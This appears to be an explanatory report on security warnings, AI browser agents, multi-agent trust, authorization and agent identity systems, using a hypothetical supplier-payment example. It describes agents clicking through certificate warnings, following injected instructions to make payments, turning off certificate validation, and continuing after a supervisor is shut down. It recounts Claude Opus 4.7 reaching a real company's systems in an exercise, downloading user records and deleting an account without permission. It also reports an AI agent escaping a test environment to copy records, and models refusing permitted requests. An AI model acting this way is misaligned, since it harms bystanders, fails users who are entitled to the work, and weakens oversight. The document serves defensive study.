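Laboratory studies probably make people look more careless than they are. In a 2007 study, 53% of 57 participants ignored a warning while logging in to a bank, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did so. When other researchers repeated Sunshine's experiment, 46% of participants said they had clicked through the warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

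### Twenty-five million real warnings

Akhawe and Felt avoided this problem by measuring what people did on their own computers. In May and June 2013, Firefox and Chrome recorded how users who had agreed to share statistics responded to about 25 million warnings. The table gives the percentage of warnings that users clicked through. Firefox's figure for certificate warnings comes from users of a test version.

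| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2 | 23.2 |
| Phishing | 9.1 | 18.0 |
| Certificate | 33.0 | 70.2 |

Users heeded five of these six warnings most of the time. Chrome's certificate warning was the exception, perhaps partly because Chrome repeated it on every visit, while Firefox could save a user's decision to accept a faulty site. Suppose a user turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. If Firefox saves the decision, it shows two warnings, and the user ignores 50% of them. Chrome shows ten, and the user ignores 90%.

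Chrome also gave users no way to open some important sites, such as PayPal and Twitter, when their certificates failed. These blocks made up 20% of its certificate warnings, against 1% in Firefox, and the table excludes them. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap.

The design of the warning also matters. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015), in *Improving SSL Warnings*, tested a new warning on people who used pre-release versions of Chrome. With the old warning, 31% turned back. Simpler wording in the old layout raised this only to 32%. The same wording raised it to 58% in a new layout, which had a bright blue button for leaving and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". When Chrome released this version to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

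People were safer, but they hardly understood the danger any better. In a survey, 38% of those who read the old wording chose the right description of the threat, compared with 49% of those who read the new wording, which is no better than guessing.

### When ignoring a warning makes sense

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Herley gives a reason other than laziness for why users ignore warnings. Following security advice takes effort every day, while the attacks it prevents are rare, so the effort can outweigh the harm avoided. Herley calculated that if users spent one minute a day reading web addresses to avoid phishing, their time would be worth about a hundred times all phishing losses. Herley also writes in the abstract, quoted in Schneier's *Users Rationally Rejecting Security Advice* (2009), that 100% of certificate warnings "appear to be false positives".

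Put as a formula, turning back is worthwhile if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the warning is genuine, L the loss from an attack and c the cost of abandoning or delaying the task. If one warning in 10,000 is genuine and an attack costs $500, turning back saves five cents on average, so someone who wants to read the page should click through. For a $50,000 payment, the same warning justifies $5 worth of somebody's time, enough for a quick look at the supplier's file.

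Some of the field data fits this account. Malware and phishing warnings were almost never false in 2013, and people heeded them more often than certificate warnings. Chrome users clicked through 82% of warnings for the most common certificate error but only 57% of warnings for expired certificates, and they decided faster about the common error. Many certificate errors have harmless causes. Felt's slides, *Improving SSL warnings*, list wrong clocks on users' computers, Wi-Fi login pages and anti-virus software.

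But a blue button and a hidden link changed about a quarter of people's decisions without changing the risk, which is hard to explain if people were weighing risks against benefits. Nearly half of those who clicked through a warning did so within a second and a half. Some warnings are also genuine, and an average loss hides how serious the harm can be for some people. Felt and colleagues mention attacks on Facebook users in Syria and on users of Google and GitHub in China, and point out that a mistake can send some people to prison.

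An agent can read every web address in full for a tiny fraction of a cent, so the effort that Herley's users were avoiding almost disappears. Stopping still disrupts the task, and people still have to make that effort if the agent passes every doubt to them.

### From warning to refusing

Browser makers have tried to remove the causes of false alarms and to refuse the connection when a failed check is probably serious. HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) is an important tool for refusing connections. A website that uses it tells browsers to connect only over HTTPS for a set period, often a year, and not to let users bypass certificate errors. Browsers also have a built-in list of such sites, which protects users on their first visit.

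Refusal suits these sites because their owners have committed to keeping their certificates valid. If a certificate expires, visitors can't get in, so the owner has a strong reason to fix it, as well as the means. A warning would leave visitors to guess whether the owner made a mistake or they are under attack. Mistakes are also easier to recover from under HSTS than under HPKP, the pinning scheme that locked out Smashing Magazine's readers, because a new certificate from any trusted CA restores access.

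When software refuses to connect, the check works even if the user isn't paying attention. Showing the company name beside the web address relied on users looking at it, and few people seemed to notice when Chrome hid it. But false alarms must be rare, or people will switch to software that lets them through.

### Eight browser agents and a bad certificate

A browser agent is a model that operates a web browser on a user's behalf. In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these products in autumn 2025. They sent each agent to a page with an expired certificate and asked for a summary, which showed whether the page had loaded.

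For self-signed certificates, which a site signs with its own key instead of getting one from a CA, the researchers used a more natural task. Each agent had to find the cheapest shoes on a shopping page they had built, where one product link led to another domain with a self-signed certificate. The user had never mentioned that domain, so the agent had no reason to think the user trusted it.

The phishing test used a harmless page on Google's Safe Browsing list, which Chrome and Firefox use to warn people about dangerous sites.

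| Product | Expired certificate | Self-signed certificate | Listed phishing page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use | Warning | Warning; agent asked the user | Warning |
| Claude for Chrome | Warning | Warning; agent refused | Warning |
| ChatGPT Agent | Did not load | Did not load | No warning |
| Perplexity Comet | Warning | Warning; agent refused | No warning |
| Amazon Nova Act | Did not load | Warning; agent refused | No warning |
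| Google Project Mariner | Warning | Warning; agent asked the user | No warning |
| Director | No warning | No warning; agent went ahead | No warning |
| Browser Use | Warning | Warning; agent went ahead | No warning |

Director and Browser Use also gave no warning about a revoked certificate.

In Browser Use, the browser displayed the warning about the self-signed certificate. The model, a version of Claude Sonnet, clicked through it to finish the shopping task, much as many of the laboratory participants had.

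Most of the other failures were in the software around the model. Director's model never got a certificate warning, and in six products the model got no warning about the phishing page. The companies had built these products from ordinary browsers but lost a protection that people expect when they use those browsers directly.

When a warning did appear, the models mostly behaved well. Of the six agents whose products displayed one for the self-signed certificate, three refused to continue, two asked the user and one went ahead. Claude Computer Use, which also ran a Claude Sonnet model, was one of the two that asked. The instructions and tools around a model may therefore matter as much as the model, although the two versions of Sonnet may have differed.

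These products have probably changed a lot since. Perplexity had fixed the missing phishing warning by early December 2025, and Google gave the report it received the second-highest priority. OpenAI and the makers of Director dismissed theirs.

Agentic browsers can also weaken the same-origin policy, which browsers have enforced since 1995 to keep one website from reading another's data. A University of Washington team reported in April 2026 that four of seven agentic browsers gave attackers ways around it. For example, an agent may read a page that has a malicious site embedded in it, then follow that site's hidden instruction to send it a summary of the whole page. The team carried out this type of attack in ChatGPT Atlas. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer, and the least risky one, Firefox's AI Mode, could also do the least.

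### Model brands as a reason for trust

Many agents now delegate parts of a task to other agents, called subagents. The delegating agent, or orchestrator, has to decide whose report to believe and who may change files. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the names attached to subagents influence these decisions.

Each of the 1,890 tasks gives the orchestrator a job, such as freeing disk space, and four subagents to do it. The orchestrator can't change files itself. One subagent has private instructions to pursue a risky goal, while the other three serve the user. The orchestrator sees a list that may show each subagent's model, whether that model is a top or an economy version, or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. The researchers sometimes gave true labels, sometimes swapped or reversed them, and sometimes hid the identities.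 They tested 16 combinations of eight models and three harnesses. A harness is the software that runs an agent and connects it to tools and other agents.

The orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response in 26% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 75% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that response determined the action taken rose from 18% to 25%. When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72% of cases on average, and in 48% in the best system.

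The labels may not explain the whole increase. Each combination of settings used only one of four line-ups of models, and in the paper's examples the line-up changes along with the label. Acting on the risky response did not always cause damage. The system with Kimi K3 as orchestrator acted on it in 92% of the contradicted cases, yet had the lowest harm score of all 16 systems.

The timing results support checking before acting. When all four subagents had reported and one contradicted another, the risk kept spreading in 13% of tasks if the correction came before the first action and in 57% if it came later. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96% of cases.

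### Three defences against a misleading label

Mao and colleagues then tested three defences, all with one orchestrating model, Minimax-M3:

- Hiding identities removes model names from everything the orchestrator sees.
- Attesting identities means that software confirms which provider and model is behind each subagent and tells the orchestrator.
- Checking before acting means that software blocks each change until the subagent has first made a fresh, read-only check.

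The table gives the harm left at the end of a task, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 100 (severe and lasting).

| Harness | No defence | Identities hidden | Identities attested | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attesting identities increased harm in every harness, although the change in OpenClaw is too small to mean much. The attestations were all true, but they proved only whose model was running. One subagent was dangerous because of its private instructions, which the attestation did not cover. Mao and colleagues think the proof gave the label more influence by making it more credible. A valid certificate for a look-alike domain can mislead people in the same way.

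Hiding identities was the defence that helped most consistently, improving 20 of 24 results (eight measures in each of three harnesses). Orchestrators overlooked security risks less in all three harnesses, but the final harm rose slightly in two. There is therefore stronger evidence that hiding names improves decisions than that it prevents damage.

Checking before acting improved six of the eight measures in OpenCode and Pi, but only two in OpenClaw. OpenClaw often failed to pass on what the subagents had found, and its orchestrators received a safer response in only 20% of tasks, so they had little to compare. Final harm changed by no more than about a point in any harness. In OpenCode, this defence also increased the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds.

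The check may have prevented so little harm because the software required the subagent to look at something before each change but did not test what the subagent concluded. A subagent with a risky goal could satisfy the rule by reading a file and then make the change. A payment program that compares an account number with the supplier record is stricter, because it stops the payment if the numbers differ.

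These identities were model brands, so the results only partly apply to organisations. A model's brand is weak evidence that its advice is safe, but a payment agent needs to know whether it is dealing with Brightwell. Hiding Brightwell's identity from the whole system would make a correct payment impossible.

But an agent can be trusted too much because its identity is proven. If someone plants instructions in an email that Brightwell's invoicing agent reads, the agent's credentials stay valid, and a payment agent that sees "verified supplier" may too easily accept a new account number from it. One possible remedy is for ordinary software to use the identity while the model sees only "supplier A" and judges the request by its content. Mao and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

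### Rules in code or judgement in the model

A program that compares two account numbers gives the same answer every time, however urgent or friendly the email is. A model's answer can vary, and attackers can keep trying. If a model catches 99% of forged invoices and thieves send 200, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%, by the same formula as for the 100 CAs. That formula assumes the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not, which may help the thieves, because a forged invoice that fools one agent will probably fool others that run the same model. A thief can practise on one agent and then send the forgery that worked to many companies.

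The argument for relying on models is that they are getting better at checking. The newest models that Zhao and colleagues tested always opened the second record when a search reported two matches. In the tests by Mao and colleagues, the stronger model in each family left less harm than the cheaper one in every harness where both ran. Models can also detect problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an invoice for brochures the company never ordered. Someone or something also has to work out which Brightwell the user means before a program can look up the account number.

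A model's judgement is worth using, but it isn't enough on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the strongest models in tests by Mao and colleagues, yet it still acted on about half of the risky responses that another subagent had contradicted. A model also can't heed a warning that its browser doesn't display.

Checks in code can also fail, because developers can switch them off or lose them when adapting a browser, as the missing phishing warnings show. Developers therefore need to test each protection in the finished product. An agent may also get around a check. For example, when a download fails because of a bad certificate, a coding agent can often rerun the command with validation turned off. The company must therefore ensure that the agent can't change the check or get the same result another way. For payments, this means that only the program that compares account numbers should hold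 the bank credentials.

For irreversible acts, the evidence favours checks in code wherever a reliable record exists to compare against. The model can still add protection if it can stop a payment that the code would allow but cannot release one that the code has blocked. Using both will delay more genuine payments than using either alone. If the code wrongly stops 1% of them and the model wrongly stops 2%, the total could reach 3%.

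### The alarms that reach a person

Some blocked payments will be genuine, for instance because Brightwell has changed banks, and a person has to decide about those. How attentive that person stays depends largely on how many alarms are false.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 payments a year, of which 10 have forged details, and its checks stop 99% of the forged payments and 1% of the genuine ones. The reviewer sees about 110 alarms, of which about one in 11 is real. If the checks wrongly stop only 0.1% of genuine payments, there are about 20 alarms, and half are real. In either case, the alarms give the reviewer a much better reason to look than the certificate warnings Herley described. If the agent also asks about every small doubt, real alarms again become a small share of the total, and the reviewer will learn to approve everything.

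Chrome's redesigned warning suggests how to present these alarms. The screen should make holding the payment the easy choice, and show the old and new account numbers side by side. Before releasing the money, the reviewer could be required to enter the name of the person at Brightwell who confirmed the change by phone. Akhawe and Felt found that an extra click did little to deter people who had already decided to continue, and entering a name takes more effort than a click.

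## Identity does not give permission

Suppose the reviewer phones Brightwell and confirms that the new account belongs to the printing firm. The call shows who owns the account, but not whether the company has authorized the payment. An agent in the middle of a task can miss this difference.

### A real company with almost the right name

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines security exercises in which Claude models reached real systems. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. According to its instructions, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions did not list the systems that belonged to the exercise.

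After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions on the intended target, the model searched more widely and found a real company with a nearly identical name. In its reasoning, the model described the website and its 433 users as real, but it still downloaded users' records and deleted an account. In three other runs of the exercise, the same company was mistaken for the target.

Anthropic later replayed the transcript and questioned the model at various points. 89% of the time, the model answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time it answered that it had authorization. Its usual explanation was that the organisers had probably made an arrangement with the company, since the exercise network could reach the site. When the researchers asked who had given permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model admitted every time that it had no permission. But it rarely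 raised the issue on its own, and its reasoning questioned ownership or authorization only 1.5% of the time when the researchers reran key moments.

The researchers also changed one piece of evidence in the transcript and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of reruns in which the model acted on the real company.

| Added to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further | Total |
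|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9 | 20.8 | 69 |
| A domain registration record showing a years-old business | 50.0 | 16.7 | 67 |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | 20.8 | 2.1 | 23 |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The registration record made almost no difference because it is evidence of identity, and the model already treated the company as real. The notice and the operator's message, which were evidence about permission, both changed what the model did.

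Perfect certificates would not have helped. The company's server could have proved that it held the key for its domain, and the model would then have had an authenticated connection to a company whose systems it had no permission to access. The exercise lacked a list of permitted systems, which ordinary software could have used to refuse the connection, however similar the names were.

### What a few dozen reruns can show

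Anthropic doesn't give the number of reruns, but every percentage in the table is consistent with 48 per row. If the reruns were independent, the true rate would probably be between 55% and 80% for the unmodified transcript and between 13% and 37% with the notice. These ranges don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The gap between 69% and 67% is a single rerun, and a sample this small could easily miss a real change of ten points in either direction. Zero in 48 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

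All the reruns also continue a transcript in which the model had already worked on one task for hours, and Anthropic warns that some of the bad behaviour may carry over from earlier steps. The figures therefore show what influenced this model in this situation, but can't show how often agents attack bystanders.

The effect of the operator's message may not last either. In another incident, involving Claude Mythos 5, a reminder of the task's limits stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when it was three turns old. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 incident.

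Newer models held back more often when rerun from the point where Opus 4.7 found the company. Mythos 5.1 held back on the next step in about 82% of reruns and Opus 5 in about half, compared with 17% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic also tested a separate classifier that reviews each action before it runs. It would have blocked 55% of Opus 4.7's actions, and in a limited number of reruns the model generally left the real company alone after the classifier blocked an action.

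### Verified parties and other people's business

An agent can also treat a verified identity as evidence for a claim that the identity's owner has no right to make. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, asked an agent to choose between two software packages. One package's description falsely claimed that development of its rival had stopped. The agent chose that package in all 72 trials when the description was unsigned, and in 69 of 72 when the publisher had attached a valid signature. In half of the replies to the signed version, the agent cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Thirteen other agents were fooled in about half of their decisions on average, though some were never fooled and others almost always were.

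The proposed remedy checks whether the publisher of a claim owns the package the claim is about. A registry can look this up without knowing whether the claim is true. Used as a filter, the check stopped 130 of the 131 attacks that had otherwise succeeded and affected none of the 348 honest choices. It doesn't catch false claims that publishers make about their own packages.

A payment agent needs a similar rule. Brightwell Printing may announce a new bank account for itself, which the agent confirms with the usual phone call. If Brightwell Printing announces a new account for Brightwell Logistics, the agent should ignore the message, even if the sender's identity is certain.

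### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an older form of the problem at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

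The compiler was supposed to use its own permissions for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it could not specify to the operating system which it was using. Checking file names would not have solved this, because users sometimes had good reasons to name a file in another directory, and any list of sensitive files would soon have been out of date. Each patch made the rules more complicated, until the conditions for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

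*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. Taken literally, this also describes a correct payment. Brightwell has no right to move its customer's money, the payment agent does, and the agent pays because Brightwell sent an invoice. A payment to a thief differs only in that nobody entitled to spend the money approved it. A useful check therefore has to cover what somebody approved as well as who sent the request.

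With AI agents, a request can be hidden in ordinary text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user lets an agent summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that it only had permission to read, and the finance agent pays with a valid credential. The bank can authenticate the caller, but it can't tell that the user never asked for a payment.

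### What agent frameworks check

Many developers build agents on frameworks, which connect a model to its tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them let developers limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks values such as the payee or the amount against a policy before running a call. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain carried out a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Developers can add their own checks, so the finding applies only to the default behavior.

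Mellafe Zuvic's own gate compares the account with a list of verified accounts and the amount with a ceiling, and refuses anything the policy doesn't cover. It blocked the same call, 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and 29 more from an attacking model that could read the reasons for each refusal. The prepared attempts had exposed a bug in an early version, which let through an amount set to the special value "not a number" because that value did not count as greater than the ceiling. The gate also allowed all ten legitimate requests in one test, but with so few requests, the true rate of false refusals could still be as high as 26%.

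Without such a gate, the model has to judge permission itself, often without the facts it needs. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined the OpenClaw harness and three related systems, none of which gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user may do. It also tested ten models on 135 pairs of identically worded requests, where the model should carry out one request and refuse the other. In a third of the pairs, the request appeared in a verified colleague's document, and only the list of permissions determined whether the agent was allowed to carry it out.

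The models got both halves of a pair right 5.8% of the time when they had no information about permissions or sources, and 49% of the time when they had both. If software had also blocked every forbidden call, the rate would have reached only 63%, because the models still failed to carry out 37% of the permitted requests. When they gave a reason, it was most often that the data was sensitive. Such software can only block forbidden calls, so it can't correct an agent that refuses permitted ones. The tests ran in April and May 2026 on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and newer models may do better.

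### References that carry permission

Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for its statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without permission to write to the billing file has no capability for that file to give the compiler, so the attack fails before the compiler has to judge anything.

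Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished*, call the usual alternative to capabilities ambient authority, which is permission that a program uses without selecting it. The compiler in the original confused deputy example worked this way, and so does an agent that makes every tool call with the company's full bank access. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that when programs pass capabilities to one another as references, capabilities are fundamentally different from ordinary access control, not just another way to store the same permissions.

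To pay Brightwell's invoice using a free-text payee, the agent gives the payment program a name, an account number and an amount, and the program pays. With a payment token, a manager first approves the invoice in the accounts system, which then issues a token for one payment of $50,000 to the account in Brightwell's supplier record. The agent can choose whether to use the token, but it can't change the account or the amount, or use the token for more than one payment.

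| What goes wrong | Free-text payee | Payment token |
|---|---|---|
| A forged email gives a new account number | The thief gets the money | The email has no effect, because the agent can't enter an account number |
| The agent confuses the two Brightwells | The wrong firm gets the money | The agent has no token for Brightwell Logistics, unless that firm also has an approved invoice |
| The agent pays twice | The company loses $50,000 | The program refuses the second payment |
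| The supplier record already contains a thief's account | The thief gets the money | The thief gets the money |
| The manager approves a fake invoice | The thief gets the money | The thief gets the money |

The token moves the choice of payee from the agent to the people and software that approve invoices. They can still choose wrongly, but a stranger's email can't change the payee after they approve the invoice.

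Tokens don't prevent every confusion either. An agent that holds fifty of them may use the wrong one, especially if it tries each in turn until one works. Miller and colleagues warn about this habit and recommend keeping track of what each permission is for. Here that could mean labelling each token with its invoice number and having the payment program check the label.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) tested a looser version of this design. Software outside the model issues a short-lived token for each tool call. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money allows one call and expires after 30 seconds. The agent still names the recipient, but the software rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted text. On AgentDojo, a common benchmark for attacks that plant instructions in an agent's data, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 33% of the time without the system and never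 with it. For the older GPT-4o, the rate fell from 46% to 5%. Some of the remaining attacks used values or data fields that the policy did not cover.

### Flexibility, delegation and revocation

Tokens make agents less flexible. People use agents partly to avoid specifying every step, and no policy can anticipate every legitimate step. With Suresh and Gao's system, the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that agents completed fell by 3 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7 with GPT-5.4. In Progent, a rival system, the model writes its own policy for each task. With GPT-4o, agents completed 68% of the tasks under Progent and 78% under Suresh and Gao's system. Progent's agents often failed because its policies blocked values that the model had not anticipated.

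Requiring tokens for invoices seems to add little work, because companies already approve invoices and the approval can issue the token. A file dialog can work the same way, giving the program access only to the file the user chooses. Tokens suit a research agent less well, because nobody knows in advance which pages it will need. Such an agent could have standing permission to read public pages and need a token only for actions that are hard to undo.

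Delegation is a harder problem because, as *Proof-of-Continuity* points out, anyone who holds a token can use it, whether or not they are continuing the original request. Miller and colleagues argue, however, that the designer of a true capability system can control where permissions spread, because a program can pass a reference only to programs it can already reach. This doesn't apply to a token that is just a string of characters, because an agent can paste it into an email.

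Suresh and Gao therefore tie each token to one agent and one session. An agent may pass on a version for the same action and resource, but that version can't allow more uses or expire later, and it must allow fewer further handovers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces the principle that a holder can weaken permission but never strengthen it when passing it on to earlier work on capabilities. In Suresh and Gao's tests, the software rejected all nine attempts to widen a token or use it in another session. These limits aren't quite enough for payments. If an agent with a token for one payment gives a one-payment copy to each of two helpers, neither copy exceeds the original, but together they allow two payments, so the payment program has to count every use against the original approval.

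Capabilities can be revoked with a method that Redell described in 1974. Miller and colleagues cite it in reply to critics who also claimed that revocation was impossible. Instead of giving Bob direct access to a resource, Alice gives him access to a go-between that forwards his requests and that she can switch off. When she does, Bob loses access, and so does anyone he shared it with. A payment token can work the same way if it points to an entry in the payment program's records. Cancelling the entry disables every copy of the token. Because the program checks its own records, an attacker can't defeat the cancellation by blocking a query, as an attacker can with certificates.

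Revocation matters more when agents start other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents may keep running after someone shuts down the supervising agent that started them. If their permissions derive from the supervisor's token, cancelling that token prevents them from paying anyone, even though they keep running.

### Permission at the moment of payment

Revocation works only if something checks the permission again before the agent's act takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 flaws, all since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with parts that the approval screen had hidden. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a change that should have ended it, as when a user approved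 a script and its contents changed before it ran. Thirteen of the flaws were in OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common such flaws are in other products.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that whichever service makes a change permanent should check permission in the same indivisible step. To pay Brightwell's invoice, the payment program would need a single approval that is still valid, covers this exact account and amount, and rests on facts that still hold. Suppose a manager approves the invoice while the supplier record shows the old account, and the record then changes to a new account. The manager approves the invoice again, then phones Brightwell, hears that the firm never changed banks, and withdraws the second approval. The first approval is still valid. If the program checked separately that some approval is valid and that some approval matches the current record, the first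 approval would pass one check and the second would pass the other. The money would go to the new account, although no valid approval covers it.

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when they lose permission partway through a task. The agents' instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. The table shows how many runs ended in an unauthorized change when the service did not check this.

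| Model | No signal | Could look up the status | Received a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider's security filter blocked some requests. The first column makes the agents look worse than they were, since in 22 of the 36 runs the agent had no way to see the change. The three strongest models nearly always obeyed a notice. A status tool helped only if the model used it, and GPT-5.6 Sol used it in 34 runs but Sonnet in only 12.

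Even a careful agent can check the status a moment before the manager withdraws approval. In matching runs where the service checked permission as it made the change, no unauthorized change went through, which follows from the design. This check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

The check is harder when one organisation records the approval and another makes the change, because neither can freeze the other's records. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived, single-use permission for one exact act. It stays valid until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval. A shorter lifetime reduces how long a withdrawn approval can still be used, but makes more legitimate acts fail. With sixteen simultaneous requests for separate records, about 96% finished within a limit of 0.1 seconds, and nearly all finished within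 0.3 seconds.

Such reservations would protect the whole payment only if the bank accepted them. Until it does, the company's last chance to check is when its own payment program sends the instruction. A manager who withdraws approval after that has to ask the bank to stop the transfer.

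## Proposed naming and identity systems for AI agents

A bank could honour a reservation from a company's payment program only if the two sides' software could identify each other. Since 2025, domain registries, security companies and academic groups have published competing designs for doing this between organisations. Most bind an agent to a domain name or a public key through mechanisms that websites and SSH servers already use. A payment agent could use these designs to confirm that it has reached Brightwell's invoicing agent, but none would show who holds the bank account on the invoice or which of two customers named Sophia Silva a request concerns.

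The designers of these systems mostly want to solve a different problem, which is identifying an agent's owner. On October 30, 2026, an intruder copied a large number of records from a sales tool used internally by WorkOS, a maker of login software. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name, and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It* (2026) reports that the intruder was an AI security agent that had escaped from a researcher's test environment. WorkOS failed to trace the owner, but the researcher came forward after reading the company's first notice. A credential naming the owner would have shortened the search only if WorkOS's systems had rejected agents without one, because nothing else forces an escaped agent to present its credentials.

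### How the Agent Name Service registers an agent

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is the broadest of the designs based on the domain name system. It began with *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), which proposed a universal directory of agents with six-part names. The version that Courtney and colleagues published in April 2026 needs only a version number and a domain after its fixed prefix, so Brightwell's invoicing agent might be ans://v1.0.0.invoices.brightwell.test. A third party called a registration authority handles the registration:

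1. Brightwell sends the authority the agent's domain, its version number, at least one address where other agents can reach it, and a public key.
2. The authority checks that Brightwell controls the domain, using the same ACME challenges as Let's Encrypt.
3. It obtains two certificates for the agent, or one if Brightwell already has a suitable certificate for the domain.
4. It enters the registration in a public, append-only log. From then on, any change needs a new entry.
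5. It gives Brightwell the certificates and the text of several DNS records, which Brightwell publishes.

Brightwell keeps its private keys, and the authority never handles them.

One certificate is an ordinary web certificate for the domain, and it stays in use when the software changes. The other, the identity certificate, contains the agent's full name, including the version. It has to come from a private CA, because industry rules forbid public CAs from putting a name of this form in a website's certificate. A relying party must install the private CA's root certificate before it can check any agent's identity certificate.

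The version number is meant to deal with a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. Under ANS, every change to an agent's code or configuration requires a new version, a new registration and a new identity certificate. Even a company that returns to an older release must register it under a new number. But the protocol doesn't inspect the running program, so if Brightwell swaps the model without declaring it, the old certificate keeps working. The log proves only which version Brightwell declared and when. Courtney and colleagues leave proof of what is running to future work.

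ANS does better with domains that change hands. The authority repeats its domain check at each renewal and each new version, and a separate monitor watches the public record of who registered the domain. If control has changed, the authority must revoke the old registration. This would help an agent whose address book still lists a domain that Brightwell let lapse.

An attacker could also use the same rule against Brightwell. When a new operator registers an agent on a domain that already has one, the authority must revoke the earlier registration. Taken literally, this means an attacker who diverts the authority's traffic long enough to pass the ACME check could get a registration and cancel Brightwell's at the same time. Revocation is permanent, so Brightwell would have to register again. A waiting period, with a notice to the existing operator, would make this attack much harder.

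### What the client has to check

The registration is useful only to a client that checks it. The April draft defines three tiers of checking:

- Bronze is the ordinary certificate check that any HTTPS client makes.
- Silver adds a DANE check of the server's certificate.
- Gold adds the log. The client confirms that the log contains the registration, that the certificate matches it and that the registration is still active.

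Courtney and colleagues call verification "a client-side act, not a property the RA [registration authority] assigns". Two customers can therefore connect to the same Brightwell agent and reach different tiers, and a "Gold" badge on Brightwell's website would prove nothing to them. Anyone can run the checks without an account with the authority, but a client that stops at Bronze gains nothing from ANS.

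The draft also lets a client fall back to Silver if the log doesn't respond, as long as the client records the downgrade. An attacker who can block traffic to the log can thus remove the extra protection, much as an attacker can block a browser's revocation check. An agent's operator can attach a signed receipt to the agent's public description so that clients can verify the log entry without contacting the log. But a receipt can't show a later revocation, so the client still needs a recent statement of the agent's status. For a $50,000 payment, the company should set a minimum tier and hold the money if its software can't reach that tier.

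One company may run both the registration authority and the log, and Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that it could then forge entries without any independent check. Their main remedy is to publish the log's root hash regularly on an outside ledger. This makes old entries hard to rewrite, but it does not expose an entry that was false from the start. Another weakness is that the signatures default to P-256, the elliptic curve that Chrome plans to stop trusting for CA keys in March 2027, although the draft requires software to support a change of algorithm.

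### The $50,000 payment with ANS in place

Suppose an invoice arrives from an agent at invoices.brightwell.test, and the paying company's supplier record lists brightwell.test as Brightwell's domain. Ordinary software compares the two, connects and runs all three checks. If a thief has tricked a careless CA into signing a certificate for Brightwell's domain, the Silver and Gold checks fail because the thief's certificate matches neither the signed DNS record nor the log. This improves on an ordinary HTTPS connection. The payment agent could then ask Brightwell's agent to confirm the account number, which is much safer than taking it from an email.

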